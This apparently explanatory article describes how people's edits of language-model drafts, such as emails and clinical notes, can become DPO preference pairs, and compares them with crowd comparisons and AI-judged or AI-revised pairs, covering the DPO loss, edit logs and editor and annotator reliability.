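# Human edits of language-model outputs as DPO preference pairs, compared with crowd annotation and AI self-correction

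## Preference pairs, DPO and the ways of making a pair

People who use a language model at work often correct what it writes. A consultant asks for an email to a client, gets a draft, cuts a sentence, fixes a date and sends the result. The draft and the sent version form a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one somebody preferred. Developers train language models on such pairs to make the preferred kind of response more likely. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

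The consultant's change is a production edit, one that a person makes because they need the text for their own work. Most pairs come instead from paid annotators who pick the better of two outputs, or from a model that does the picking or rewrites the draft. Every pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "winning" and "losing"), and DPO applies the same formula to all of them. But the pairs differ a good deal in who wrote the responses and how the two responses relate to each other.

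### Learning from one text and from two

The simplest way to learn from a good text is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability based on everything before it. The product of these probabilities is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of a whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. SFT takes example responses and changes the weights to reduce

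$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which makes each token $y_t$ of the example more probable after the tokens $y_{<t}$ that precede it.

For the email, SFT would train the model to imitate the sent version and would not use the draft. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) describes how translation companies have usually handled corrected machine translations the same way. They discard the raw translation, and any later training uses the corrected one as a new reference text. This loses the editor's judgement of what was wrong in the raw translation.

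Using both texts requires some assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

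The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that pairs can determine only the gaps between rewards, since adding the same amount to every reward changes none of the probabilities. A pair therefore shows that the chosen email was preferred to the other one, but not whether it was any good.

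### The DPO loss

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to earn high reward. A penalty discourages it from drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. This objective has a known best solution,

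$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward, which comes to $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The second term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap that Bradley-Terry needs. What remains contains only the language model and its reference copy, in the form of a log-ratio for each text:

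$$\rho(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The log-ratio is positive if training has made that text more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. Bradley-Terry turns the gap between the two log-ratios, times $\beta$, into a probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the DPO loss for one pair:

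$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big).$$

The whole expression inside the sigmoid is the margin. Training averages the loss over all pairs and needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

Suppose the reference model gives the consultant's sent email a log-probability of −60 and its own draft −40. Training starts from an exact copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0) = -\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Every pair starts with this loss, however unlikely its texts are. If some updates then move the sent email to −58 and the draft to −43, the log-ratios become +2 and −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and the loss falls to 0.474. The pair also has less effect on the weights, because its gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which falls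 from 0.5 to 0.38.

In this example, the model still assigns its old draft a much higher log-probability than the edit (−43 against −58). DPO changes relative probabilities and need not make the chosen text more probable than the rejected one. Berger and colleagues accordingly got their best translations by running SFT on the corrected texts first and then training with a preference loss. The loss would also be 0.474 if the log-probability of the edit had fallen by 1 and that of the draft by 6, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

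The constant $\beta$ sets how far the model must move to express a given preference. Suppose people prefer the first of two emails 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of building its Llama 3 models, the loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by 10. At that point the model's odds of producing the first email rather than the second have grown about 22,000-fold. With $\beta = 0.5$, a difference of 2 is enough, and the odds grow only about 7-fold, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. An editor's pair has only one verdict, with no opposing votes, so its loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. Berger and colleagues chose a loss variant with a fixed target for that reason.

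### On-policy and off-policy text

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. A text is on-policy if it is a sample from that model, and off-policy if a person or another model wrote it. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) stresses that DPO draws no samples during training. It trains on a fixed set of pairs, so even pairs that began as the model's own output gradually become outdated as its weights change. Meta dealt with this by training in six rounds and using mainly the newest batches of pairs for DPO.

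Papers use the term "on-policy" differently. *P²-DPO* (2026) counts any text as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some tiny probability. A lightly edited email might pass this test even though no model ever sampled it. The same paper argues that DPO cannot learn from texts the reference model would never generate, because the gradient vanishes. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so this argument holds only in a limiting case. At the first training step, the margin is 0 and the gradient factor is one half for every pair, including pairs with improbable texts.

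The evidence is mixed on whether training on off-policy text gives worse results in practice. *CroCo* (2026) trained the model EuroLLM-9B with DPO on pairs of its own outputs, then repeated the procedure with outputs from another model, aya-3B. Training on its own outputs improved results in 10 of 14 settings, while training on aya-3B's outputs gave gains of at most 1.7 points and often none. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy data helps mainly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference in open-ended writing. Writing an email to a client is mostly open-ended, though some details, such as a delivery date, can be right or wrong.

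Developers have also changed where they get their pairs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that around the release of the Tülu 3 models in November 2024, developers thought they needed to include some outputs from the model being trained. In 2025 the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams instead took all chosen responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and all rejected ones from a very small model in the same family, on the theory that the difference between the two responses matters more than their origin.

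### One email, four pairs

Suppose a user prompts a model for a short note telling a client, Ms Okafor, that her report will come on Thursday. The model's draft includes "I hope this email finds you well", a mention of "a slight delay" and an apology for any inconvenience.

The consultant who asked for the note deletes the pleasantry, puts in "Thursday by noon" and adds that the auditors' figures came late. The edited email is the chosen text and the draft is the rejected one. The edit implies the preference, so no one records it separately. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes the process formally. A context $x$ arises in the user's work and may include the surrounding document and a calendar. The model samples a draft $y$, and the user turns it into $y'$ according to an unknown distribution $q(y' \mid x, y)$. If the user accepts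 the draft unchanged, then $y' = y$, the two log-ratios are always equal, and the loss stays at $\ln 2$ with no gradient, so DPO learns nothing from it.

In a crowd comparison, the developer samples two emails from the model and a paid annotator picks the better one. Both texts are on-policy if they come from the model that DPO will train. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They had to infer what the writer of the prompt wanted and, as the paper acknowledges, could guess wrong. Similarly, an annotator who reads the request to Ms Okafor can't know about the auditors.

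In an AI-judged pair, a model replaces the annotator. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed a model the task and two candidate responses and asked which was better. They recorded the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" and "2", then repeated this with the candidates swapped and averaged the results, because models tend to favour one position. This gives a graded label, such as 0.6 to 0.4. They used these labels to train a reward model, whereas the plain DPO loss above uses only which response won, not by how much.

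The last procedure keeps the first draft and has a model improve it. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise its own response against a written principle and then rewrite it, often several times. They used the final rewrites for SFT and left preference learning to a second stage, in which a model judged pairs of samples. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the draft and its rewrite as the preference pair. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the drafts, and the stronger GPT-4-turbo revised them. A reviser might well tighten the note to Ms Okafor and restore the missing Thursday, which is in the prompt, but it could only invent a reason for the delay.

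In self-correction, the same model writes the draft and the revision, and the revision becomes the chosen text. This text is only loosely on-policy, because the model wrote it after seeing the draft and an instruction to improve it, while DPO computes the revision's probability given the prompt alone.

| Procedure | Who writes the chosen text | Who supplies the label | On-policy text |
|---|---|---|---|
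| Production edit | The professional, starting from the draft | The professional, by editing | The draft, if the model in training wrote it |
| Crowd comparison | The model | A paid annotator | Both texts, if the model in training wrote them |
| AI-judged pair | The model | The judging model | Both texts, on the same condition |
| AI-revised pair | The revising model | Nobody separately; the instruction to improve implies it | The draft; in self-correction, loosely, the revision |

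### Selecting a text and writing one

In a comparison, a judge chooses between two existing texts, which adds one bit of information about them. Editing reverses this order, as Berger and colleagues observe, because the editor starts with one text and produces the second by trying to improve it. A comparison can only mark as chosen a text that a model has already produced. If both sampled emails say "a slight delay", the annotator can't introduce a specific day, such as Thursday, by choosing one of them.

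Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that a DPO update leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the pairs. Their proof treats each response's probability as a separate quantity. In a real network, all responses share the same weights, so changing the probability of one also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Even so, DPO has no way to teach the model a fact that appears in neither the prompt nor any of the responses.

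The edit also depends on the draft, and much of the theory of DPO assumes otherwise. Pan and colleagues derive where training ends up when chosen and rejected texts are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected texts from the reference model, this is $\pi_w$, so the model learns to write like the source of the chosen texts. Treating the chosen and rejected texts as independent is a simplification even for comparisons, and it is wrong for edits, because the consultant's email keeps much of the draft's wording and a different draft would have led to a different email.

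Misra and colleagues put another assumption in its place, which they call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal model for that user. The user turns $y$ into $y'$ more often than the reverse, in proportion to how much more probable $y'$ is under the ideal model. Edits then follow Bradley-Terry, and DPO is as well justified as it is for comparisons. But this requires the user to occasionally change the better email back into the worse one. An editor who only edits in one direction violates the equation, and most professionals are probably closer to that.

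### Where the practice came from

Translators were correcting machine output long before chatbots, and they call the result a post-edit. In 2024, Berger and colleagues used old post-edits from public competitions as preference pairs, including Microsoft's translations of Office material into Russian. Outside translation, *RLHF-V* (2023) had already collected human corrections to segments of responses from models that handle both images and text. It trained on them with a form of DPO that gives the corrected segments extra weight.

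In 2024, Meta used edited responses to train Llama 3, a major general-purpose model. Annotators compared two responses, usually from different models, and for some prompts also improved the one they preferred, which gave a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected. The annotators were paid and worked on an assigned task. They could rewrite the response themselves or give the model feedback and have it do the rewriting, so some of the edited texts are machine-written. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues interpret the process as aiming more for higher quality than for small, clean differences between the texts. Misra and colleagues turned to people who edit for their own purposes in writing and coding assistants, although their experiments used simulated users.

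## Which drafts get edited at work, and how the logs become training pairs

An edit made at work can become a preference pair only if the software saved the model's draft. After a consultant corrects and sends a note, the sent folder holds only the corrected version, and the draft may no longer exist. A developer who wants to train on edits has to store the draft before the user changes it, along with the model's full input.

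### From draft to pair

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated drafting and editing in a framework called PRELUDE. The framework measures each edit by the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the final text. The goal is to reduce the total over many rounds without training the model. A language model infers a likely preference behind each edit, such as "bullet points", and the assistant adds the preferences inferred in similar past contexts to its prompt. The same records of drafts and edits could be used for DPO training.

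Hospitals already hold many such records because of ambient scribes, tools that transcribe a medical visit and draft the clinical note for the clinician to correct and sign. At the University of California, Irvine, the patient record's audit trail preserves both the draft and the signed note. Cho, Guo and colleagues recovered 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections from it, covering 34,726 visits and 241 clinicians (*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, 2026). They first had to join text fragments that shared a note number and section label.

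Forming the pair is then simple. OpenPipe, a fine-tuning service, recommends saved user edits to its customers as a source of DPO pairs. For users who ask for a new version instead of editing, it suggests using the output they finally accept as the chosen text and the first one they turned down as the rejected text.

Most developers filter the pairs before training. Berger and colleagues removed translations that were very short or very long, partly because the long ones used up their computers' memory. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a stricter filter. The system logs each bullet point of a case summary before and after a support agent changes it. A language model and human reviewers compare the two versions, and only clear improvements go into training, which includes DPO. This removes edits that reflect one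 agent's taste or one unusual case. But it means the pairs are chosen partly by an AI and partly by people who did not handle the case.

### The missing reasons

These logs rarely record why someone made a change. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 314 pairs of note sections from Irvine in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* and counted 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, or nearly six per pair. They point out that the texts alone are not enough to tell whether a change reflects personal style, local custom or caution about risk.

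For a second study, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues asked 30 clinicians directly why they edit the drafts. Some edits corrected plain errors, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Others had little to do with accuracy. One clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, for legal protection in case the diagnosis changes. A neurosurgeon makes sure the note lists enough weeks of physical therapy, because insurers require the therapy before approving an operation.

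DPO treats all of these edits the same way, as evidence that the final text is preferred to the draft. Six changes made to one note for six different reasons share a single label. A developer who hopes to make a scribe more accurate may therefore also make it more cautious or better at satisfying insurers without intending to, though some users would welcome that.

### Drafts that nobody changes

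DPO learns nothing from an unedited draft, so only drafts that somebody changed yield useful pairs. The share of edited drafts varies widely. In the translation data that Berger and colleagues used, editors left 5,263 of 9,290 English-Russian drafts unchanged (56.7%), but only 448 of 7,000 English-German ones (6.4%). The Russian collection therefore supplies fewer usable pairs despite being larger, 4,027 against 6,552. The Russian drafts were Microsoft's Office translations, while the German ones were translations of Wikipedia by a different system, so the two shares cannot be used to tell which editors were more demanding.

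Berger and colleagues kept the unedited drafts for training, because some of their methods include an SFT term, which can learn from a single text instead of a pair. This assumes that editors approved of the drafts they left unchanged. That is reasonable for a translator whose job is to check every sentence, but less so for a busy doctor.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) followed 31 physicians who tried an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. Of 960 notes with editing data, 14.9% had no edits. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. In a separate sample of 356 drafts, the physicians reported missing information in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. Taylor and colleagues recommend that hospitals track the share of unedited notes, since a change may mean that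 physicians are checking less carefully.

Physicians had no safety concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, yet they edited 85% of the notes with editing data. If the two samples are comparable, physicians edited many drafts that had nothing seriously wrong, so an edit does not necessarily mean that the draft contained a serious error.

Some people also edit far more than others. Among 207 Irvine clinicians with enough notes to compare, Cho and colleagues found 28 who seemed to restructure drafts wholesale and four whose sections all showed zero change. Medical specialty did not significantly explain the difference. The 28 would supply a good deal of training signal for DPO. The four would supply none, and they may have been satisfied with the drafts or may not have been reading them.

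Users can also abandon a draft altogether. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) started from 98,311 pairs of sections and excluded 35,500 because the clinician's version was empty or the clinician's specialty was unknown. An empty final section may mean that the clinician rejected the whole draft, but it leaves no chosen text for a preference pair unless the developer wants to train the model to leave sections blank.

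In chat tools, people often show their dissatisfaction in the next message instead of editing the answer. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns. An automated reading of their messages found positive or negative sentiment in about 8%, most of it negative. When a complaint leads to a better answer, the complaint was part of the prompt for that answer, so anyone pairing the two answers would have to treat the second as a response to the original question.

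### How noticing errors shapes the data

Suppose an assistant writes 500 emails. One hundred contain a misspelt client name, which is easy to notice, and another hundred contain last year's price, which is harder to notice. The other 300 are fine, and users leave them alone. Users correct 90% of the names and 20% of the prices.

The log yields 90 pairs about names (82%) and 20 about prices, although the two errors were equally common. Of the 390 unedited emails, 90 contain errors, or nearly one in four. If the developer adds all 390 to SFT as approved examples, the model also trains on 80 wrong prices. If an email contains both errors, a user may make a partial edit, fixing the name but missing the price, which leaves an error in the chosen text.

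A developer who knew these rates could correct the imbalance by weighting each name pair by 1/0.9 and each price pair by 1/0.2, so that each type again counts as 100 errors. To learn the rates, someone would have to check a random sample of emails, including those that users left alone. Even with a weight of 5, the twenty price pairs provide only twenty examples, and weighting can't recover errors that users never notice.

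Crowd comparisons do not have this problem. An annotator who overlooks the wrong price must still pick one of the two emails, so the pair stays in the data, though its label is less reliable.

### Facts the model could not have known

The consultant told Ms Okafor that the auditors' figures had come late, a fact that wasn't in the model's input. Additions like this are common in medicine. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 visits from a deployed AI scribe across more than 50 specialties. It estimates that over 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one ungrounded edit, a change to the clinical content that nothing in the model's input supports. The added facts may well be true, because a doctor can read a test result or talk to a colleague without the scribe recording it.

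Training on such edits can still teach a model to make things up. Suppose three clinicians add potassium levels of 5.1, 4.2 and 3.8 to different notes, and none of the transcripts mention potassium. Nothing in the transcripts determines these numbers, so the model can't learn to predict them, but it can learn that good notes include a potassium level. It may then start supplying a plausible one. Similarly, a model trained on the consultant's emails might learn to give clients a specific excuse for every delay.

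Jeong and colleagues tested this with simulated edits, since no real clinical edits are public. Three small open models drafted summaries of hospital stays from a public database, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the summaries clinicians had written for the same patients. After SFT on the edited drafts, all three models' summaries shared more medical terms with the clinicians' summaries but were less faithful to the patient records. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the medical-term overlap score rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while the accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a 1-to-5 scale.

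To fix this, they had GPT-5.5 split each edited summary into separate changes, check them against the patient's records and restore the draft's wording wherever a change lacked support. Models trained on these filtered texts kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to the records. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten patients. They judged the untrained model better grounded than the one trained on raw edits for eight patients. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained one for nine.

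The filter matched clinicians' judgement of whether a change had support 78% of the time on one model's drafts, so some unsupported facts probably remained. The filtered text is also a mixture that no clinician approved. These experiments used SFT, so the size of the effect under DPO is unknown. DPO would probably have an effect in the same direction, because the added facts are part of what distinguishes the chosen text from the rejected one.

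Another remedy is to give the model the missing information. Several clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues wanted the scribe to read the patient's chart. If the scribe has read a chart that includes the potassium level, a clinician who adds the level to the note is correcting an omission, and the model can usefully learn from the edit. The same edit can therefore be good or bad training data depending on what the model saw. To tell which, a developer needs the exact input the model had when it wrote the draft, not a later version of the chart.

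### Whose work the logs cover

Production logs contain the requests people actually make, in their real proportions. This makes them useful for improving the same product, but the data are narrow. In the Irvine logs, 97.3% of sections came from progress notes and 87.7% from office visits. Clinicians there could also choose which sections the scribe would draft, and some used it only for sections they thought it drafted reliably, so there were few drafts to correct in the sections they trusted least.

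Logs also come from people who chose to use the tool and kept using it. The Davis physicians were volunteers. Nam and colleagues found that Google developers whose messages were more negative in the first weeks were somewhat less likely to be using the assistant a month later, though the correlation was weak (0.15). If the most frustrated users leave early, their corrections are missing from later data.

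With crowd comparisons, the developer decides what annotators see and can request a thousand examples of a rare task. The prompts may still come from real users, as many of InstructGPT's did. Synthetic data gives the developer even more control, since a model can generate prompts and revisions for any subject, but the developer must then guess what people will ask and which mistakes will bother them.

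Some collections fall between these types. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven scholars spent about a year looking for questions that language models answered badly by the standards of Islamic ethics. They marked the models' answers as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and wrote or approved better ones. Pairing the good answers with the unacceptable ones gave 5,386 preference pairs without a separate round of labelling. These pairs were a by-product of expert work, but they are not production edits, because the project paid the scholars for each sample and they did not need the answers themselves. The scholars also selected for failures on purpose, discarding every question that all the models had answered satisfactorily. Edit logs select for failures too, but only because people leave good drafts unedited.

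### Private logs and simulated users

Few outsiders can check any of this on real data because Google does not share its developers' raw logs and the Irvine notes contain protected health information. Irvine tells patients that software is transcribing their visit, but that notice alone does not settle whether a company may train a model on the corrected note. Clinicians in the interviews wanted their institution to standardise consent so that they would not have to handle it alone at every visit. Removing personal details helps protect privacy but can also remove the correction. In the content analysis by Guo and colleagues, 8.8% of the edited passages involved changes to names, pronouns or other identifying details.

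Researchers who lack access to real logs often simulate the users. In the PRELUDE experiments, which covered summaries and emails, GPT-4 played the user. In each of 200 rounds per task, it first judged whether the draft met a preset preference, such as a casual tone for a review sent to a colleague, and rewrote the draft only if it did not. Gao and colleagues added the first step because GPT-4 always changed something when they asked it to edit directly. An unedited draft in these experiments therefore always means approval. The simulation leaves out users who skip an edit because they are in a hurry, or who abandon the draft and write the email from scratch. Misra and colleagues adapted the same two tasks to compare ways of training on edits, so their results do not show how well those methods work on real logs, where some edits are missing.

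## How reliable the preference in each kind of pair is

DPO treats the chosen text in every pair as the better one. Berger and colleagues argue that edits meet this assumption almost automatically, because an editor writes the second text as an improvement on the first. They call the resulting preference reliable "by construction". Someone who compares two finished translations, by contrast, may have to weigh better terminology in one against smoother prose in the other.

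An edit is good evidence of what the editor wanted. The consultant who replaced "a slight delay" with "Thursday by noon" surely preferred the new version. But showing that the new version is better, or that other people would think so, takes separate evidence.

Human edits appear to improve machine drafts on average. In the translations used by Berger and colleagues, post-editing raised scores from XCOMET, a model that rates translations out of 100, from 92.8 to 95.6 for German and from 93.1 to 95.3 for Russian. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had professional writers edit 1,057 machine-written paragraphs and found that experts largely preferred the versions other experts had edited. In medicine, the review *For the record* reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

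Some of the edits in these averages made the text worse. In *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024), professional linguists edited GPT-4's German translations, and expert raters then marked the remaining errors. The share of error-free passages rose from 33.5% to 45.7%, but some passages ended up with more errors than before. When a Gemini model revised the same translations, the average error score worsened slightly, from 3.30 to 3.36.

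### Two groups of editors and the same translations

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, counted how often editors succeed. They had three commercial systems translate English abstracts of natural language processing (NLP) papers into French. Sixteen NLP experts and four people from a translation programme then edited the translations to the standard of a French journal. The second group, which the study calls translators, included students and professors. For 24 texts that both groups had edited, the researchers marked each passage that was wrong in the machine translation or that an editor had changed.

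| What happened to the passage | NLP experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the editor corrected it | 255 (52.6%) | 194 (44.8%) |
| Wrong, and still wrong after a change | 30 (6.2%) | 33 (7.6%) |
| Wrong, and the editor left it alone | 68 (14.0%) | 131 (30.3%) |
| Correct, and the editor spoiled it | 33 (6.8%) | 26 (6.0%) |
| Correct, and the editor put in another correct wording | 99 (20.4%) | 49 (11.3%) |

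The percentages are shares of all marked passages, including those that were already correct. Among passages that were wrong in the draft, the experts left 19% untouched and the translators 37%. Both groups still improved the texts, raising the average quality score from 62 out of 100 for the drafts to 78 for the translators' versions and 87 for the experts' versions.

The changes matter most for DPO because they are the only differences between the chosen and rejected texts. The experts made 417 changes and the translators made 302. In both groups, a little over 60% of the changes corrected an error, and about one in twelve made a correct passage wrong. The groups differed mainly in how many errors they missed, and DPO gets no preference signal about an error that remains in both texts.

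The comparison has some weaknesses. Minder and colleagues encouraged the experts to edit translations of their own papers, so the experts knew exactly what the English meant. There were only four translators, so one person's habits can shift the result, and all the most severe errors came from a single text by one translator. The translators may also have held back on purpose, since they are trained to make only necessary changes.

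About a quarter of the experts' changes replaced one correct wording with another. Some of these changes probably reflect taste, and others may follow a local convention. In the clinical notes that Guo and colleagues studied, for example, clinicians turned paragraphs into bullet lists and moved surgical history into its own labelled field. Clinicians at a hospital with a different template might prefer the unedited draft.

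### Accepting what is already in the draft

An editor may leave an error because they don't know enough to recognise it. People also accept things in a finished draft that they wouldn't have written, an effect known as anchoring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists got 82% right when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

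Something similar happens with text. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors. Since 35% to 45% of 20 is seven to nine people, four to eight physicians per faulty draft must have edited it and still let the error through. In a log of their edits, those replies would be the preferred texts.

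Editors correct errors more reliably when the errors stand out. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts described a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. Highlighting suspicious words also helps. In the translation experiment *QE4PE* (2025), when the software highlighted parts of the text, editors changed 16% to 20% more of the critical errors that the researchers had planted. Without highlights, editors evidently miss some errors that they are able to fix.

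The quality of the draft also affects the quality of the final text. Liu and colleagues had professionals edit a strong and a mediocre machine translation of the same German test set. After editing, the translations' error scores still differed by 0.85, down from 3.15. The editors also changed only 35% of passages in a human translation, compared with 68% in GPT-4's, although the human translation contained more errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors are harder to notice in familiar-looking prose. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors edited scientific abstracts less when they thought the text was easy to read. If errors are harder to notice in such prose, editors may catch a smaller share of them as models learn to write more naturally.

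### How often annotators agree

Annotators who compare two outputs have no single draft to defer to, but they often disagree. Berger and colleagues justify using edits partly by citing *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), which found that people rank translations less reliably than they rate them. Kreutzer and colleagues had 16 university students rate 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 students compare the same translations in 400 pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

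Before any adjustment, ratings and comparisons were almost equally reliable, with alphas of 0.23 and 0.24. Kreutzer and colleagues then corrected the ratings for how strict each rater was and dropped participants who contradicted themselves, which left eight raters with an alpha of 0.51 and five comparers with 0.39. A later summary, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), quotes these figures. When the researchers instead dropped the most disputed translations, the alpha was slightly higher for comparisons (0.35) than for ratings (0.32).

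Newer studies suggest otherwise. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, asked professional translators to mark errors in single translations, mark errors in two translations side by side, or pick the better of two. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.23, 0.36 and 0.24 respectively for English to German, and 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24 for Chinese to English. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) also found that experts on aesthetics agreed more when they compared images in pairs than when they scored them. These results give little reason to think that comparisons are less reliable than ratings. But agreement on translations is low with either method, so Berger and colleagues still have reason to look for something better.

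*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual agreement between annotators of chatbot answers in earlier work at 60% to 75%. Expertise doesn't necessarily raise agreement. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each judged. The two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, although they could also choose a tie. Where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of cases.

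People also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They argue that some annotators have no preference and answer because the task requires it. An editor with no preference can leave the draft alone, so this kind of noise should be rarer in edits.

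### What AI judges get wrong

AI judges agree with each other much more than people do. Jin and colleagues had three doctoral students and six language models judge 300 pairs of answers. The students agreed with each other on 77% to 80% of pairs, and the models on 90% to 96%. The models' higher agreement could mean that they are more accurate, or that they make the same mistakes.

If everyone's errors were independent and every verdict were a choice between two answers, the average agreement rates would imply that each student is right about 88% of the time and each model about 96%. Students and models would then agree on 85% of pairs. They agreed on 83%, so there is little sign of a large bias that the models share and people lack, though this rough calculation can't detect a bias common to both. The answers also came from 65 models of very different sizes, which probably made many pairs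 easy to judge.

The three open models that Jha tested as judges on a different set of pairs were much less reliable. They reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order of the two answers. Changing only the required format of one judge's reply altered more than half of its verdicts, and 146 of these moved from the first answer to the second while only 3 moved the other way. All three also agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

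Both human annotators and models can mistake length for helpfulness or prefer a fluent wrong answer, errors that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as common in preference data. A judge may also favour writing that resembles its own. The translation experiment by Liu and colleagues offers indirect evidence of this, because the Gemini model changed human translations more than machine ones, while human editors did the opposite. But the human translations also improved more than the machine ones after the model's revisions, so a preference for its own style does not fully explain the changes.

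### Errors that average out and biases that do not

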